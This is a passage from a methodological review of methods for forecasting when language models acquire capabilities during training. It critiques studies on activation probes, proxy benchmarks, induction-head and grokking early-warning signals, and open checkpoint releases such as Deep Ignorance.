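| Model | Trained on step | Applied to step | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | last | 0.751 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 100,000 | 656,000 | 0.747 |
| Apertus-8B | 400,000 | 2,627,000 | 0.743 |

Their abstract summarizes this as "earlier predicts later", but the forecast lead time is zero. Only the network's weights come from the earlier checkpoint. The activations come from the later checkpoint, which has to exist before the network can score it.

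One of their experiments confirms this. When they added random noise to the weights of the checkpoint at step 800,000, the predicted average score fell from 0.516 to 0.456, while the true score fell much further, from 0.498 to 0.292. A forecast made at step 200,000 could not have reacted to that noise, which is what a scrambling test checks.

The network's AUROC fell only slightly under the same noise, from 0.789 to 0.760. The network may mostly be ranking questions by difficulty, which changes little with the model's state. Liu and colleagues don't report a baseline classifier that uses only the question text, which would show how much of the 0.789 depends on the model.

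The method is still useful as a faster substitute for testing. It takes about 3 minutes per checkpoint instead of 47, after 8.4 hours of preparation, so it saves time overall after about a dozen checkpoints.

The network could forecast pass rates if it were trained on activations paired with later results. With an origin at step 800,000 and a horizon of 400,000 steps, it could train on activations from steps 200,000 and 400,000, labeled with the pass rates from steps 600,000 and 800,000. It would then use the activations at step 800,000 to predict pass rates at step 1,200,000, without using any data from after the origin. The naive baseline is each question's pass rate at step 800,000. Pass rates on most questions probably change little over those 400,000 steps, so the informative questions are those the model usually fails at the origin and later learns to answer.

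### Ranking training runs by proxy tasks

A behavioral method can also forecast an ability by measuring something else. In *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues wanted to know early which of several training recipes would produce the model best at using software tools. Pretrained models can hardly use tools, so they measured the ability after fine-tuning each finished model on examples of function calls.

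They started from 42 candidate proxy tasks, ordinary benchmarks that do not involve tools, and gave each task $j$ a weight

$$w_j = \frac{a_j\, f(c_j)}{\sum_i a_i\, f(c_i)}.$$

The alignment $a_j$ is the correlation between scores on the task and scores on the tool-use benchmark T-Eval across 34 public models. The consistency $c_j$ comes from small models trained for the purpose. It is the variance in scores between models trained on different data, divided by the variance between models trained on different random samples of the same data. The function $f$ compresses extreme values into the range from 0 to 1. A task gets a high weight if its scores correlate with T-Eval scores and depend more on the training data than on chance. Zhang and colleagues dropped tasks that scored too low on either measure. The prediction for a recipe is the weighted sum of its proxy scores at a checkpoint.

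The test covered six recipes (two learning-rate schedules, each with three ways of filtering the data) at 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, with one run each of 3.6 trillion tokens. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs of recipes each method put in the wrong order. Random guessing would get 7.5 wrong on average.

| Method | 1.8B, T-Eval | 1.8B, CIBench | 7B, T-Eval | 7B, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
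| Proxies at 0.5 trillion tokens | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Proxies at 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Proxies at 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxies at 3.6 trillion | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unweighted average of proxies | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Validation perplexity | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Scaling-law extrapolation | 10 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

CIBench is a second tool-use benchmark that was not used to set the weights, so it serves as a partly held-out target. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with the other three on CIBench at 3.6 trillion tokens, the end of pretraining, when only the effect of fine-tuning is left to predict.

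The early rows understate the proxies' accuracy because the published counts treat ties as errors. Up to 2.4 trillion tokens, the two learning-rate schedules had not diverged, so each recipe had the same proxy scores as its counterpart with the other schedule. This made three of the 15 pairs ties. At 0.5 trillion tokens, 14% of the way through training, the proxies correctly ordered 10 of the other 12 pairs for the 1.8B models and all 12 for the 7B models, on both benchmarks.

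The proxies also rank the 7B recipes more accurately than the 1.8B models' final T-Eval scores do. Ranking by those scores gets 4 of the same 12 pairs wrong because the two best data filters swap places between the sizes. The proxies already reflected this swap at 0.5 trillion tokens. However, the two filters differ by only 0.27 points on T-Eval under one schedule and 0.72 under the other, so another seed could reverse their order. With the ties removed, the early evidence consists only of ordering three data filters correctly at two model sizes, and the paper reports no preregistration.

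| Study | Target | Forecast origin | Predictor | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Which training sequences the finished model can recite | 16% to 86% of the run | Behavioral: what the checkpoint can already recite | Smaller finished models |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a checkpoint usually answers a question correctly | The target checkpoint itself | Internal: activations read by a small network | Loss on the question, linear probe |
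| Zhang and colleagues | Order of six training recipes by tool use after fine-tuning | 14% to 100% of pretraining | Behavioral: weighted scores on other benchmarks | Perplexity, scaling-law extrapolation, unweighted average |

An internal indicator for tool use would have to rank the recipes better than these proxies do at 0.5 trillion tokens. The early fine-tuning that Snell and colleagues used is a more direct behavioral alternative to the proxies. Zhang and colleagues already had a method for fine-tuning models to use tools. Applying it to the checkpoints at 0.5 trillion tokens and testing the resulting models would have shown whether the proxies add anything beyond what early fine-tuning reveals.

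## Whether a forecasting rule carries over to a new training run

A forecasting rule is useful only for a run that has not finished, and that run will usually differ in training text, optimizer settings or size from the runs used to derive the rule. There is little evidence that rules still work after such changes. Xun's probe results were weaker on OLMo 2 than on Pythia, and Howe's induction rule, which had passed its first two blind tests, failed when the learning rate and batch size changed.

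### A delay that stretches with the run

Howe's frozen rule predicted copying 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token head appeared. To find out what controls that delay, Howe trained more models with either the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or the batch size halved or doubled. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Applied to the original median of 975 steps, these ratios give delays of about 2,200 and 2,300 steps, so copying would have appeared about 1,100 steps after the frozen interval ended. A registered test of whether a single cause explained the delay failed because both settings mattered.

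Howe then looked at ratios instead of differences. Across 80 runs, the alarm went off at a median of 0.843 of the time to emergence. Half the runs fell between 0.825 and 0.865, and all of them between 0.739 and 0.898, although the emergence times themselves varied threefold. Inverting the median gives

$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\, t_{\text{alarm}},$$

so an alarm at step 10,000 predicts copying at about step 11,900. The original seeds, the two blind tests and the trap language can account for 60 of the 80 runs, which leaves only about 20 with altered optimizer settings.

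Because this ratio came from finished runs, Howe fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, then tested it once at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside the interval, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step, and no new blocked run set off the alarm. With five successes in five runs, the true coverage could still be as low as 55%. The interval was also wide, since its ends are the lowest and highest ratios from the 80 earlier runs, rounded outward.

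The proportional rule is much less precise than the fixed one. For an alarm at step 5,500, which is typical of the original seeds, the fixed rule gives an interval of 300 steps and the proportional rule gives one of 1,375. The original 30 events all fell within 1,750 steps of one another, so the wider interval hardly helps to tell an early seed from a late one.

The ratio may stay constant across learning rates because a model trained at half the learning rate follows roughly the same path at half the speed, which would move every milestone by the same factor. Howe instead hypothesizes that the parts of a model compete for weight updates, so that induction is delayed while there is other structure to learn. If the speed explanation is right, the ratio should not stay constant when the learning rate changes partway through training. Large runs usually begin with a warm-up, in which the learning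 rate climbs from near zero. If the alarm and the event both fall within the warm-up, the model learns faster after the alarm than before it, and the proportional rule will predict the event too late.

The formula in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* has a similar problem. It includes the batch size and sequence length but not the learning rate, so it predicts that induction emerges at the same time in all of Howe's learning-rate variants. It also predicts that halving the batch delays induction by about 29%. If Howe's ratio of 0.84 held in the runs with half the batch, induction there came more than twice as late. The formula came from models trained mostly on ordinary text, and the runs that contradict it used an artificial language, so either result could be unrepresentative.

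### An early signal without a date

The commutator defect, which Xu (2026) used to study delayed generalization in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, shows no such constant ratio. To measure it, Xu updates one copy of the model on two batches of training examples, one after the other, and a second copy on the same batches in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, scaled by the sizes of the updates. A large defect means that the order of the updates matters, which happens where the loss surface is strongly curved. Xu's method issues a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

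On SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 runs generalized, and the alarm came before generalization in 11 of them. It came 47% of the way to generalization at the highest learning rate and 2.6% of the way at the lowest. A rule that multiplies the alarm step by a constant would therefore need a factor of about 2 at the highest rate and 38 at the lowest. In three runs with different learning rates, the alarm came at step 1,000, but the runs generalized at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. Even two runs with the same learning rate and alarms at step 1,500 generalized at different times, at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

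Xu fits the lead time as a power of the generalization step and reports an $R^2$ of 0.990. Most of that fit follows from how the lead time is defined. It is the generalization step minus the alarm step, and the alarm step is usually small, so the two fitted quantities are nearly equal. A forecaster knows only the alarm step, which is a poor guide to when the run will generalize. The alarm may also go off in runs that never generalize. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in such runs, well past the criterion's tenfold threshold.

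Studies also differ on how much a recipe change delays generalization. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds that the time to generalization varies with the learning rate to the power −0.50 and with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the power −0.64. Halving the learning rate would increase that time by 41%, and halving the weight decay would increase it by 56%. In Xu's modular arithmetic runs, halving the learning rate doubled the time. A developer therefore can't use an exponent from another setup to correct a forecast.

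### Why the quietest alarm failed

Howe tested forecasters of delayed generalization on 466 runs, in which small transformers did modular arithmetic or simpler networks classified handwritten digits. Some runs used ordinary training, while in others Howe made alterations that changed the time to generalization by up to about a hundredfold. Howe's companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), describes these alterations. One adds a training objective that makes activations similar for examples with the same answer, and another controls the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights.

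In ordinary runs, the weight norm is a good predictor of when a model will generalize. Howe's best forecaster combined it with other features and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, or 60% of the delay before generalization, with no false alarms on runs that could not generalize. On new preregistered runs, it gave 18,000 steps of warning, against a registered minimum of 5,200. Howe then fitted the forecasters on ordinary runs only and applied them to altered ones. The median warning from the weight norm alone fell to zero, and the combined forecaster's performance also dropped sharply.

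A forecasting rule can fail on a new training run when it relies on a regularity of ordinary training that the new recipe removes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an alarm predicts generalization when a network's activations have become organized by answer. Some networks reach that point but never generalize because their weights are too large, so some alarms are false. Requiring a weight norm below 30 removes these false alarms, and it misses no network that generalizes in ordinary training, because all of those have norms below 30. But if a new run holds the norm at 40 and uses the extra objective to help the network generalize anyway, the alarm never goes off.

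Dropping the weight-norm condition brought back false alarms on blocked runs that resembled successful ones, though the simpler probe still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning on the altered runs. In the arithmetic domain, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate at 5% or below, and the blocked runs showed more signs of progress than the successful runs did before generalizing.

The best compromise combined the probe with a range of acceptable weight norms, which Howe took from earlier work on how the norm affects generalization instead of fitting it to the ordinary runs. This rule gave 12,400 steps of warning on the altered runs, or 53% of the delay, and missed none of them. Howe concludes that an understanding of the mechanism carries over to new recipes but fitted thresholds do not. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic failed on digits, and vice versa. But the range and the benchmark's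 training alterations both came from the companion papers, so the range may not be fully independent of the runs that tested it.

### A rule that worked on another model

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, fitted a rule on one language model and applied it to another with different training data. The rule uses how a model represents facts about a term to estimate how often the term appeared in the model's training text, rather than to forecast future capabilities.

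Take the relation between musicians and their instruments. Let $s$ be the model's activations for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and $o$ its final activations just before it predicts "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues approximate everything the model does in between by a single linear map,

$$o \approx W s + b,$$

with $W$ and $b$ averaged over eight examples of the relation. They then score the map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same word as the model. Causality is how often editing $s$ with the help of the map makes the model give another musician's instrument. A relation with high scores has a good linear representation.

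They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate word counts from these scores, the language model's accuracy, and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. They used OLMo 7B and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They tested only on relations left out of the fit and adjusted the counts for the total amount of training text. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

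| Predicted count | Fitted on | Tested on | With the linear-map scores | Accuracy and probabilities only | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer ("trumpet") | OLMo | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| The answer | GPT-J | OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Both terms together | OLMo | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Both terms together | GPT-J | OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The rule carries over clearly from OLMo to GPT-J but only weakly from GPT-J to OLMo, where its advantage is smaller than the variation between trials. Some individual estimates are far off. "Princess Diana" appears about 27,000 times in GPT-J's training text, but the rule estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

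A factor of ten is a useful tolerance for estimating roughly what a closed dataset contains, but it is useless for dating an ability. If an ability appeared around step 5,000, any prediction from step 500 to step 50,000 would count as correct. The method also estimates a property of the data from a finished model, so its success doesn't show that a forecast of capabilities would carry over to a new training run.

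Their checkpoint results are closer to a forecast. In OLMo, a relation usually had a nearly perfect linear representation once its two terms had appeared together often enough, whether that happened early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 joint appearances in OLMo 7B, 4,400 in OLMo 1B and 1,100 in GPT-J. Since OLMo's training order is public, a forecaster could count joint appearances in advance and predict when a relation will cross the threshold. The threshold would need adjusting for each model, since the 1B model's is more than twice the 7B model's. Representation quality is also an imperfect guide to what the model can do. The finished OLMo 7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, but its linear map for that relation scored only 44% on causality.

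### What a large run lacks

Howe lists three ways frontier models differ from these experiments: developers train one run at full scale, they have no blocked version of it, and nobody knows the precursors of most worrying capabilities. More open checkpoints would help with all three, but to different degrees.

Precursors are the hardest part of a forecasting rule to supply. Researchers can find candidates by breaking down an ability in a finished model and using open checkpoints to trace when each part formed, but the candidates must also recur in other runs. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that the broad mechanism behind a behavior tends to persist across checkpoints and model sizes while the individual components change. They also note that sparse autoencoders started from different random values can learn different features from the same model. A rule based on one specific feature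 may therefore have nothing to measure in the next run.

Getting more runs with repeated seeds mainly requires compute and publication. The largest public set is still the ten runs of Pythia-410M. Van der Wal and colleagues note that another team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 design on 210 billion tokens each and analyzed 21 checkpoints, but never released them. Publishing those checkpoints would provide a public seed series with models 17 times larger than Pythia-410M. The Allen Institute for AI has released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a partial rerun of OLMo 2 1B that starts from the original run's initial weights and has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. The two runs differ only through small unpredictable effects of hardware and software, so comparing them at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 would show how much an indicator varies even when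 the seed is the same. The rerun's first checkpoint after the start comes at about 2.1 billion tokens, by which point Pythia's induction heads had already formed.

Small models could stand in for large ones if abilities emerged on the same schedule at every size. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At all five sizes, the probes improved on a similar schedule, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but they reached higher final scores in larger models. A predicted training step might therefore carry over between sizes when a threshold on the probe score would not. However, all five sizes shared one training recipe, and a frontier run is thousands of times larger than the biggest of them.

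Open releases now go further than PolyPythias in providing blocked runs. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, some trained with extra passages inserted into their data. They chose at random how many times to insert each passage, from zero to 256. The passages they left out can be used to measure how often an indicator of memorization flags text that the model was not trained on. A single run therefore provides many negatives, but only for memorization.

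O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) come closest to blocking a capability of concern in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology, and released intermediate checkpoints for most of them. The unfiltered model reached 50% on a four-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%, and the filtered models stayed far lower. Their filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In the final stage, one version replaced the removed text with other scientific documents that a classifier had judged safe. This makes a stricter test of an indicator, because one that responds to biology in general would go off in the filtered model too.

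A team could freeze a forecasting rule on Pythia-6.9B, which has the same architecture, and apply it to both the filtered and unfiltered models. This test would expose a rule that responds to the wrong thing, but it could not show that a rule is reliable. O'Brien and colleagues' two filtered models used the same filter in the main training stage, so they are barely independent. Even two independent blocked runs without an alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%.
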